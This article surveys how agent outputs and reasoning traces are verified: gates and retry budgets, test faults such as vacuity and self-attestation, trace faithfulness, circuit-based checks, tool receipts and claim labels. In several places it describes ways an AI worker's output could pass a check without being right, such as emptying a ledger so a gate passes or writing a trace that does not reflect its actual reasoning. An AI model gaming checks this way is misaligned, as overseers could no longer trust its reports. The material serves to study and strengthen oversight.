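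File ownership also determines what happens when the gate can't read a file. Suppose the gate compares a data file the worker must produce with a reference file. If the worker's file is unreadable, the gate rejects it and the worker can try again. If the reference file is unreadable, the run stops, because the worker isn't allowed to repair it. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers classed empty or malformed work as impossible to judge, which removed 84 of 233 test cases from their error counts and made the gates look better than they were.

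The budget also has to be enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues declared a time limit in all 69 of their loops, but the software checked it only between attempts, so a single attempt in one loop with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds. They later changed the software to enforce the limit during an attempt.

### Why repairs need one limit

Larger tasks have several steps, each with its own worker and gate. Suppose an agent system collects data, analyses it and writes a report. If the report keeps failing its gate because of a fault in the data, the system can send the work back to the first step. All three steps then run again with fresh attempts.

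This can continue forever if each repair also restores the number of repairs allowed. The writing step could fail, send the work back, regain its allowance and fail again. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore set one limit, R, on repairs for the whole run, which no repair can reset. If step v allows mᵥ attempts, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × Σmᵥ.

Each of the three steps allows four attempts, so one pass through them takes at most 12. The first pass and two repairs together take at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, a limit the operator can calculate before the run starts. The software counts repairs from the log, so restarting after a crash doesn't reset the count.

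Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that giving each step its own repair limit would let two steps send work back to each other endlessly, but this would happen only if a repair could reset a step's limit. A single limit is still simpler to enforce and gives the operator one total.

### What the proof of "done" establishes

The main theorem is that if a run ends as "done", the log contains a gate's "pass" for every step. The proof goes through the program's instructions. Only one instruction can mark a step as done, it depends on the gate's verdict, and the software writes that verdict to the log first. No instruction uses the worker's claim that it has finished.

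The published procedure doesn't quite match the theorem. The theorem defines a completed run as one in which every step is done, but the procedure also returns "done" if it skipped some steps because their conditions didn't apply. Those steps have no verdict in the log.

The theorem also doesn't show that any "pass" was correct. A gate that accepts everything would satisfy it. The worker and gate must be separate programs, but the same model may have written both, and it could leave the same case out of the work and the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this the most important open problem in their paper.

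Anyone with the log can check that the verdicts are there. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if an earlier entry is changed, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The last entry needs separate protection, such as a copy of its fingerprint stored elsewhere. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all the fingerprints in it.

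Adding a model as a second judge does not make false acceptances more likely if work must pass both the original gate and the model, because any wrong result that passes both would have passed the original gate alone. However, the model may reject correct work.

### Missing evidence and self-supplied answers

Bhardwaj and colleagues identify two faults that can make a strict-looking test useless. The first, which they call vacuity, occurs when a test passes because what it should check is missing. One of their tests checked whether a financial ledger balanced and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passed because its debits and credits were both zero and it had no uncategorised transactions. A worker could finish the task by deleting the accounts.

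Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It used a list of known law reports to search a document for citations, then checked each citation it found against the same list. If an invented citation named a report that wasn't on the list, the search missed it and the document passed. Zhang's arithmetic checker had a similar fault, giving full marks to solutions in which it found no equations.

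The fix is to check first that the required material is present. The repaired ledger gate checks that all the original transactions are still there, so it also catches a worker that deletes only some of them.

The second fault, self-attestation, occurs when the thing being tested supplies the value that the test uses. The software required every "pass" to include a written reason. To check that the reason wasn't empty, it called a text-trimming function belonging to the reason object itself. An object with no text could pass the check by including its own version of that function, which returned "looks-fine". Calling Python's built-in function instead fixed this.

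The same fault appeared in an installer test that used a simulated system that always accepted the installation, although many real systems refuse it. The game-console agent had a related problem, because it chose which frames to compare when testing its own design.

### Zero errors, then 23.3%

To measure how often gates accept bad work, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged correct results and ran the gates again. They found 47 defects in a catalogue that had already passed review. In 20 cases, a gate accepted damaged work, and in 14 more, a gate still accepted damaged work after a partial repair. In another 11, a gate reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected. In the last two, a gate rejected good work. The paper's abstract counts these as 47 faulty gates, but the same gate may appear more than once. The paper also attributes all 47 defects to vacuity, which can't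 explain the two rejections of good work.

After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged results. A program had made 171 of these by emptying a file or replacing its contents with blank space or filler text. AI agents that had read the purpose of the task but not the gate's code made the other 38, for example by keeping a required heading in a contract but reversing the obligation beneath it. The gates weren't rejecting everything, since they accepted all 62 results that the program had changed harmlessly.

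The zero is weak evidence about other errors, because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same kinds of damage to find and repair the gates' faults. They then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

Three of the 14 were legal documents with all the required headings but no text beneath them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a gate for another type of document, but hadn't applied the fix to these three. The earlier tests couldn't reveal it because they removed the headings along with the text.

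The first count was 21 false acceptances out of 67, but seven of the supposedly damaged files turned out to be acceptable or impossible to label. Excluding them leaves 14 out of 60, or 23.3%. In one case, the task was to remove fixed waiting times from a set of tests. Emptying the tests also removed the waiting times, so the gate was right to accept the result. The 23.3% applies only to these gates and this kind of damage, and is not an estimate of how often real agents submit bad work that passes.

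### How retries raise the risk

A retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If a gate accepts each wrong attempt with probability α, independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of m wrong attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 5% after one incorrect attempt, about 14% after three and about 40% after ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Limiting retries, as interwhen does with its maximum of five corrections, therefore reduces this risk as well as the compute used.

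The 40% applies when all ten attempts are wrong. In practice, a correct attempt may pass first and end the run. Suppose the gate accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent has an independent 50% chance of being right on each attempt, about 5% of runs of up to ten attempts end with the gate accepting a wrong answer. If the chance is 10%, about 25% of runs do. The same gate is therefore much less reliable on tasks that the agent usually gets wrong.

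Real attempts aren't fully independent. A gate made of ordinary code normally gives the same verdict for the same file, so resubmitting identical work doesn't add to the risk of a false accept. But a worker that receives feedback may change its work just to pass the gate, and later wrong attempts may then be more likely to pass than earlier ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring the false-accept rate separately for each attempt number, but don't yet have enough data to do so.

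## What a valid trace shows about how the model reached its answer

A gate checks finished work and a step checker checks a written argument, but neither can determine whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. A trace is faithful only if it describes what produced the answer. This is separate from whether its steps are valid or the answer is correct.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how they relate. Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that Janet earns $18 from her eggs, and writes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The steps are valid and the answer is correct, but the model would have answered 18 without them. An external checker returns the same verdicts whether the model calculated the answer or had memorized it.

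Validity and correctness can also come apart, which is why LogicTrack's developers measured them separately.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has explored. It next explores the open cell with the lowest value of

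f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the Manhattan distance to the goal (rows plus columns).

If the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (3, 1), the trace begins with `create 1 1 c0 c2`, which puts the start on the open list with g = 0 and h = 2. Next, `close 1 1 c0 c2` moves it to the closed list, and `create 2 1 c1 c1` adds a neighbouring cell to the open list. A program replays these operations on its own open and closed lists. It would reject closing cell (2, 2) at this point because that cell isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that enters a wall, never reaches the goal, or leads to a different path from the one in the answer. It doesn't reject a trace for exploring cells in the wrong order, so a valid trace need not follow A* exactly.

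Each model had about 380 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 mazes. Some were trained on only the correct paths, some also on the correct search traces, and some on traces from other mazes. The table shows results on 1,000 new mazes of the kind used in training.

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
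| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |

Even when trained only on correct traces, the models gave invalid traces with 2.3% of their correct paths in mazes without loops and 18.9% in mazes with random walls. In a separate test of longer searches, this share rose from 12% for lengths within the training range to 48% for the longest searches. Conversely, in 8% of its responses across five kinds of maze, the model trained on mazes without loops wrote a trace that followed the search rules but gave a different path from the one the trace had found.

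Reinforcement learning then raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In mazes without loops, accuracy rose but this share hardly changed, so traces don't always get worse when accuracy improves.

More surprisingly, the models with traces from other mazes did much better than the model with no traces, even though a search through a different maze can't explain the path through the maze being solved. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve answers without having the meaning a reader sees in it. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests this is possible because the tokens carry information from one computation to the next, and this information need not match their meaning in English.

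### Does this apply to large models?

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model pretrained on a large body of text, on mazes without loops. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on three kinds of maze.

| Training traces | Without loops | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| From other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

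They write that their findings can generalise to such models, because training with the wrong traces did much better than the original model, which solved 1.3% of the mazes without loops. But training on paths alone is the fairer comparison, and it beat training with the wrong traces on all three kinds of maze. Training with correct traces brought a large gain on mazes with long corridors, where every correct path also had a valid trace.

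A follow-up on school mathematics likewise found no benefit from unrelated traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems of up to 15 operations. On the longest problems, accuracy was 98.8% with correct traces, 24.7% with no traces and 19.9% with traces from other problems.

The checker compares each step with the quantities it should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). To count the organs in a manatee, the trace should add the glands and the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, the total is the same, but the checker rejects the step. The checker doesn't test which operation combines the quantities, so a trace that multiplies where it should add can still count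 as valid.

On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) had invalid traces, compared with 0.5% on problems with 15. Just over half of those invalid traces had no fault visible in the text alone. Puduppully and colleagues caution that they didn't measure faithfulness and that their results don't extend directly to the most capable models. A model may write an invalid trace and still compute its answer by a sound method.

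*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well. An experiment by Jia and Mu in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) partly supports this. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore seem to constrain the answer more when the task is difficult for the model. When the model still reached the right answer, this doesn't prove that it ignored the original step, because it may have worked out the right value again from the question.

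In two other experiments, parts of the trace had little influence on the answer. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), corrupting the trace's claims about a molecule changed 1–11% of answers, while corrupting the input changed 16–78%. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends. Stopping them at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The steps after that point may be valid, but they didn't determine the answer.

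In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck rejects much of the criticism of reasoning models. He calls some earlier negative results obsolete and says that OpenAI's model is "reasoning like a human would", citing the published reasoning behind its solution of the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question. According to Quanta, the published reasoning was a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw traces private, so outside researchers can't run these tests on them. The researchers interviewed for the article, including critics, accepted that findings from small models may not hold for the newest ones.

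### Five verdicts on a physics problem

A checker can report more than one verdict without describing the model's internal computation. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asks models that can read images to answer physics questions in a fixed format with an initial state, a transition, a resulting state and an answer. A program then returns "valid", "invalid" or "abstain" for each of five checks.

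Suppose a picture shows a 2 kg cart with a 10-newton push to the right and 4 newtons of friction to the left. The question asks for the size of the acceleration. The net force is 6 newtons to the right, so the cart accelerates to the right at 6 ÷ 2 = 3 m/s². A model lists the forces correctly, writes that the cart accelerates to the left at 3 m/s², and answers "3 m/s²".

| Check | Question | Verdict |
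|---|---|---|
| Format | Are all the required fields present and readable? | Valid |
| State | Do the objects and forces match the picture? | Valid |
| Transition | Does the change obey the laws of physics? | Invalid |
| Answer | Is the final answer right? | Valid |
| Agreement | Is the answer compatible with the trace? | Valid |

Scoring only the answer would give the model full marks. A single "invalid" for the whole trace would not show whether the model had misread the picture or misapplied the physics. With separate verdicts, a reader can go straight to the transition, compare the two directions and find the mistake. This would matter if a robot used the predicted movement as well as the number.

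Bourigault calls the agreement check "faithfulness", but it only compares the answer with the trace. A model could pass by choosing an answer first and then writing a trace that matches it.

Across seven models, between 18% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 42% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) of correct answers came with invalid traces. These rates depend heavily on the checker. Adding a language model as a second judge produced 6.8 times as many error labels for four commercial models. Those models answered 79.1% of questions about the test diagrams correctly, but gave traces that the two judges combined counted as valid for only 36.3%. At least 54% of their correct answers had traces that this combined check rejected, since (79.1 − 36.3) ÷ 79.1 ≈ 0.54.

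Some rejections may be mistakes. In a comparison with human labels on 400 traces, 19% of the transition errors that the checker reported weren't errors, and it missed 25% of the real ones. One of its rules treats "right" and "accelerates" as positive and "left" and "decelerates" as negative, and requires the force and its effect to have the same sign. Applied literally, this rule would reject a correct statement that a force to the right decelerates an object moving left.

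Writing the trace affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 73.2% when it wrote a trace and 31.4% when it gave only an answer. The comparison doesn't show which parts of the trace helped, and Bourigault doesn't claim that the trace reveals the model's internal computation.

### Looking for errors inside the model

Circuit-based reasoning verification uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed it at Meta and the University of Edinburgh and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It has four stages:

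1. Researchers replace one component in each layer of the model with a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate that component. Only 128 of a transcoder's 131,072 features can be active at once, which makes their roles easier to study.
2. For each reasoning step, a program builds a graph of how the input words and active features influenced the output.
3. The program summarises the graph in a set of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
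4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The middle columns of the table show the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

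| Task | Circuit method | Best other method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The false alarms are a serious problem because wrong steps are rare. In the arithmetic data, about 120 of every 10,000 steps were wrong. The classifier would catch 114 of these but also flag about 3,665 correct steps, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. It also transferred poorly between tasks, scoring 57.0% on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, below the best other method. Zhao and colleagues present it as a research instrument that takes too much computation for routine use.

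The classifier's training labels also come from outside checks. For arithmetic and logic, a language model judged each step, and a program tested whether the simplified expression had the same value as the original. Zhao and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model. The classifier therefore estimates whether a step is correct, and a high score doesn't show that the written step describes the computation that produced the answer.

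Changing a model's internal activity provides more direct evidence about causes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and finished with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a highly active feature associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause the error, but it's a single case and explains only one step.

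### An argument the reader can rerun

A reader can find the same arithmetic error without access to the model. The equation 7 × 14 = 98 is true, but the remaining expression, 98 + 7, equals 105, while the original expression equals 147. Anyone with the problem, the steps and the rules can inspect a trace by repeating the argument to see where it fails. This works even if the model reached its answer by a different route, just as a Lean proof can establish a theorem by a different argument from the written proof.

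Rerunning the argument is enough to judge the answer, but people checking the model may also need to know why it gave that answer. Suppose a bank rejects any applicant who earns less than $30,000, and its model rejects someone who earns $28,000. The trace compares the two numbers correctly, so the rejection follows the bank's rule even if the model actually based it on the applicant's address. To find out whether the address affects the model's decisions, the bank has to rerun applications with only the address changed, including those from applicants who earn enough to qualify.

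## Ways to mark what has and has not been checked

A single answer often mixes claims that a program has checked with unchecked claims. Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether to pay a supplier in advance for three orders. The agent replies: "The three orders come to $4,120. The supplier takes 5% off for payment in advance. It is at low risk of going bankrupt."

A program added the three amounts, $1,450, $1,870 and $800, and confirmed the total. The model stated the discount without looking it up. The risk rating came from a tool that passes the question to another language model.

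If the company's software puts one "verified" badge on the whole answer, a reader may trust the discount and the risk rating because the sum is right. This is borrowed confidence, the trust an unchecked claim gains by appearing beside checked claims or coming from a trusted tool. If the sum is certainly right and the other two claims each have an independent 80% chance of being right, all three will be right only 64% of the time, despite the badge.

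Giving each claim its own status avoids this.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The three orders come to $4,120. | A program checked the sum, but not the amounts of the orders |
| The supplier takes 5% off for payment in advance. | Not checked |
| A language model rated the supplier's risk of bankruptcy as low. | Not checked |

The third claim now names the language model, because the original wording could pass for a credit agency's finding.

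### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, examine how a tool can make a claim look better supported than it is. They define a claim's warrant, meaning the grounds for accepting it, as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

A claim's warrant depends on the observations that support it and the inference rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new, independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool or another interface and the system then treats it as strongly supported, although no step added warrant.

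The paper, published in January, sorts tools into three classes:

- An observer reads the state of the world, as a sensor or a database query does.
- A computation transforms existing observations by fixed rules, for example by sorting them.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does.

Results from observers and computations can count as observations, but results from generators can't. In one of the paper's code examples, a tool called `risk_expert` sends a task to a language model. The agent's software stores the reply as a tool result, just as it would a database query result. The agent then bases its recommendation on the reply.

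The supplier's risk rating has the same origin. It may be right, and a better model would be right more often, but it is still an opinion because the tool call added no evidence about the supplier, such as its accounts or payment record.

The three classes are harder to apply than they look. A database query is an observation of the database, but the record it returns may be text that a language model wrote last week. A computation doesn't check its inputs, so the program would have added the amounts correctly even if the agent had invented the $1,870. The software therefore needs to record where each value originally came from as well as which tool returned it.

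A model's claim can also become justified after the model generates it. For example, when Lean's kernel accepts a proof that a model wrote, it has checked the proof using validated rules.

### What the self-licensing theorem assumes

Romanchuk and Bondar's main theorem states that, in agent systems of the usual design, circular justification is inevitable. They call this self-licensing. The theorem has three stated assumptions:

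1. The system treats the agent's claims and tool results as the same kind of statement.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. It gives each claim a status, which determines whether the agent asserts it, qualifies it or declines to answer, and text from language models may influence that status.

In the proof, the agent's model produces a claim, p₁, and sends it to a tool that wraps a second language model. The tool returns p₂, which counts as an observation under the second assumption and can help set the status of p₁ under the third. The status of p₁ therefore depends on a statement of the same kind, produced by "the same epistemic process".

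That last phrase is an extra assumption. It is reasonable if both calls go to the same model with the same information, but not if the second model has different training or has been given the supplier's accounts. The proof also requires at least one tool that wraps a language model. A system whose tools are all databases and calculators could satisfy the three stated assumptions without circularity, and Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the second assumption causes a problem only when the tools include generators.

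The theorem is therefore a warning about one design, and the paper applies it only to that design. Recording each tool's class removes the second assumption. The paper does not measure how often real systems make this mistake.

### Whether a second model adds evidence

As when GPT-4 judged its own answers, a second model's approval is evidence only if it approves right claims more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of an agent's claims are right, and a second model approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of approved claims that are right is then

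(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

If the second model shares most of the agent's mistakes and approves 70% of the wrong claims, the share of approved claims that are correct falls to 0.63 / 0.84 = 0.75, little better than the original 70%. One model's approval can therefore support another model's claim, but it adds less the more their errors overlap.

The overlap can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

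k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the majority vote on all questions was right only 72.0% of the time. However, the models probably agreed more often on easy questions. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the questions were drawn from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings.

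Errors overlap most between related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

A different model can find errors that a second review by the same model misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces, according to the run logs. Two Opus reviews in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus review and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash,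 a lightweight reviewer, did no better than Opus.

"Another model agreed" is therefore worth recording, together with the model's name, but under a different status from a pass by a sound checker.

### Where the specification came from

A passed check can also cover less than readers assume. Suppose a model solves a² = 2a by dividing both sides by a, which gives a = 2 but loses the solution a = 0. A program that substitutes 2 into the equation gets 4 = 4 and passes the answer. It can't detect the missing solution because it tests only the values it receives. A solver that finds all the solutions, {0, 2}, and compares them with the model's {2} would reject the answer.

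Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a single-author preprint from August, reports a similar error by a mathematics agent, which proposed a = 2 when the right values were 0 and 2. Yin distinguishes two guarantees. Let C be the set of proposed answers, and let P(x) mean that x is a solution:

correctness: P(c) for every c in C

completeness: if P(x), then x is in C, for every x

Substituting answers back into a problem can show that they are correct, but not that none are missing. Yin ranks checks on a six-level scale based on this distinction and the source of the specification.

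| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | An independent source, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | Nothing is missing, for that property |
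| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of problems | Nothing is missing, within that class |
| L5 | A universal checker for any property | Impossible |

Yin puts substitution at L2 and the comparison of full solution sets at L3. An answer from a second language model stays at L0 because it is "external but not independent". Song's results suggest that such an answer can provide some evidence, but L0 is a sensible default when nobody has measured how much the models' errors overlap.

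The scale combines where the specification came from, which mainly separates the lower levels, with how much a pass covers, which separates L3 from L4. A reader may want to know these separately. Parts of the same system can also be at opposite ends of the scale. In Safe, which checks written solutions in Lean, the kernel is at L4, but the theorem statements are at L0 because a language model writes them. Yin therefore assigns levels to individual claims and components instead of whole systems.

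Classifying a check still requires judgement. Yin's rules assign L1 to a fixed recomputation with no known answer to compare against, but that description could also fit substitution. Language models that applied the rules without seeing Yin's answers agreed well with one another (κ of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). Yin has not yet tested the rules with independent human raters.

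A higher level doesn't mean greater accuracy either. Yin's mathematics agent, which used checks at L2 and L3, solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs. The language model alone solved all 20 each time.

### Tool receipts

In March 2026, a system called NabaOS offered a way to connect an agent's claims to what its tools returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes how it works:

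1. The agent's software, not the language model, runs each tool.
2. The software writes a receipt that records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't read.
3. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a type and the number of the receipt that supports it.
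4. A program compares each claim with its receipt.

Suppose an email search returns three messages from Alice. If the model writes that Alice sent five, or that the search found nothing, the program checks the claim against the receipt, which lists three, and flags it. For an inference such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline", the program tests only whether the emails behind it exist, not whether they show any worry.

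Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Detection rates for the six kinds of error ranged from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. These rates average 87%, and the six kinds were equally common, so the 91% may be slightly too high. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

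The system gives each response a trust level. "Fully Verified" responses were correct 98.7% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the tool itself had returned wrong data, which a receipt can't reveal. "Ungrounded" responses, which had no support from a tool, were still correct 71.2% of the time, so the lack of a check doesn't mean a claim is false.

The finer distinctions depend on the model supplying accurate tags. Claude supplied tags in about 92% of its responses and open models in about 85%. The system treats untagged responses as ungrounded, but it may not detect when a model tags an inference as a direct tool result.

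The signature also protects less than the paper claims. The published formula includes only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time, although Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. An auditor would have to recompute the count from the original output to confirm it.

A receipt for the supplier's risk rating would show that the tool returned "low risk". The agent's claim would match the receipt, so NabaOS would put the claim in its highest category, direct tool output. The second model's opinion would have a valid signature but no more evidence behind it than before. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a later receipt system, provides no way to sign text from a language model or an untrusted tool. This restriction would solve the problem only if the software classed the risk tool as untrusted.

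Receipt systems also differ in who signs the receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes some schemes in which the agent signs and others in which a program controlled by the agent's operator signs. In the paper's own scheme, the service that receives the agent's request signs. This gives an outside reader the most independent record of the three, since neither the agent nor its operator can write it alone.

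A valid receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. If the software attached the receipt for the $4,120 total to the discount, every signature would be valid, but the discount would be unsupported. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, therefore bind each receipt to the exact claim in the answer, the passage that supports it and the tool calls that came before it.

### VerityGate

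VerityGate, from October 2026, checks explanations of results that another program has computed. In the test that Gupta (2026), in *VerityGate*, reports, an optimiser chooses the best credit cards for a household and a language model explains the choice. The model writes each claim as a sentence with a list of the evidence records, names and numbers it uses. A program then applies four tests, or gates:

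1. Every evidence record that the claim cites exists.
2. Every name on the claim's list is on a list of allowed names.
3. Every number on the claim's list exactly matches an allowed number.
4. The claim cites the right type of evidence, so a comparison between cards must cite a record of which card won a category.

In one of Gupta's simplified examples, the model claims that a card "wins DINING" by $691.60 over another card, amex-gold. The second gate rejects the claim because amex-gold isn't on the list of allowed names, even though the number is allowed and the evidence is of the right type. The model gets one chance to repair rejected claims, and the user sees only the claims that pass.

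The table shows the results for 150 explanations per model, before and after the repair.

| Model | Claims that passed | Passed claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

For Llama and Claude, the pass rate rose slightly but the user received fewer checked claims. A pass rate alone would hide this loss.

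A rejected claim may still be true. After the repair, all 841 of Claude's rejected claims failed the fourth gate, usually because they cited a real record of the wrong type. The third gate also rejected correct numbers because of their format, such as 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00.

A claim that passes can still be false. The gates check the model's list of what a sentence contains, not the sentence itself. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't an allowed name, but the model had left its lists empty, so the program passed the claim. All three people who reviewed it said it went beyond the evidence. The gates also check names and numbers separately, so a sentence that gives one card's earnings to another could pass, because both the name and the number would be on the allowed lists.

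Gupta warns that "verified" means only that the model's lists are consistent with the evidence, and does not guarantee the full text. Gupta says anyone who uses the system should explain this limit to their users.

### What a label should contain

Summaries often keep a claim but drop its "unverified" mark. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) therefore recommends storing a claim's status as data attached to the claim, not as words in the text.

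Other fields already store test results in this way. W3C (2009), which sets web standards, drafted a format for test reports that records who or what ran the test, what was tested, the criterion and the result. SLSA, a security framework for software, records the verifier, the time, the item, the policy and a result of "passed" or "failed". *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes that records of claims by AI agents include the claim, its source, the checking procedure, the verifier, the time and the outcome. The failures described above show why a label needs most of these parts and one additional part.

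**Claim.** The label has to contain the exact words that the check covered, so that nobody can move it to another sentence.

The label should name the program or model that did the checking, and this information should come from a record of the run. Yin found that a setting in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for screening model inputs and outputs, could turn on fact-checking without any check taking place, and contradictory facts then passed in all 30 trials. The model that wrote the claim must also be unable to create the label. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the program that displays the answer adds the mark, so a model can't produce it by typing a tick or the word "verified".

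The same number can pass one test and fail another, so a "checked" mark is incomplete unless it specifies the test. In Solatorio's example, the official figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 is 5.7%. An answer of 6% passes if the policy allows rounding to a whole number, but fails if it requires one decimal place. "Checked in Lean" is similarly incomplete because it names the checker but not the theorem. In Kadaboina's format, a claim that two cases are similar can be marked "verified" just because a program computed a similarity score, even if the score is low.

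A verdict needs more than two possible values. W3C's format has five, which the software catalogue MetaCPAN lists as passed, failed, can't tell, inapplicable and untested. "Can't tell" means a check ran without reaching a verdict, while "untested" means no check ran. Amazon's service similarly distinguishes claims that its rules do not settle from text it could not translate.

A **not covered** entry lists what a check did not examine. None of the three formats includes it among its main fields, but it prevents readers from assuming that a passed check applies to the unchecked parts too. VerityGate would use it for words missing from the model's lists, and a substitution test would use it for solutions that nobody proposed.

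These are the labels for two of the claims about the supplier.

| Field | Total | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The three orders come to $4,120." | "A language model rated the supplier's risk of bankruptcy as low." |
| Checker | Addition program | None |
| Specification | The total equals $1,450 + $1,870 + $800 | None |
| Verdict | Passed | Untested |
| Not covered | Whether these are the right orders and amounts | Whether the tool returned this rating, and whether the rating is right |

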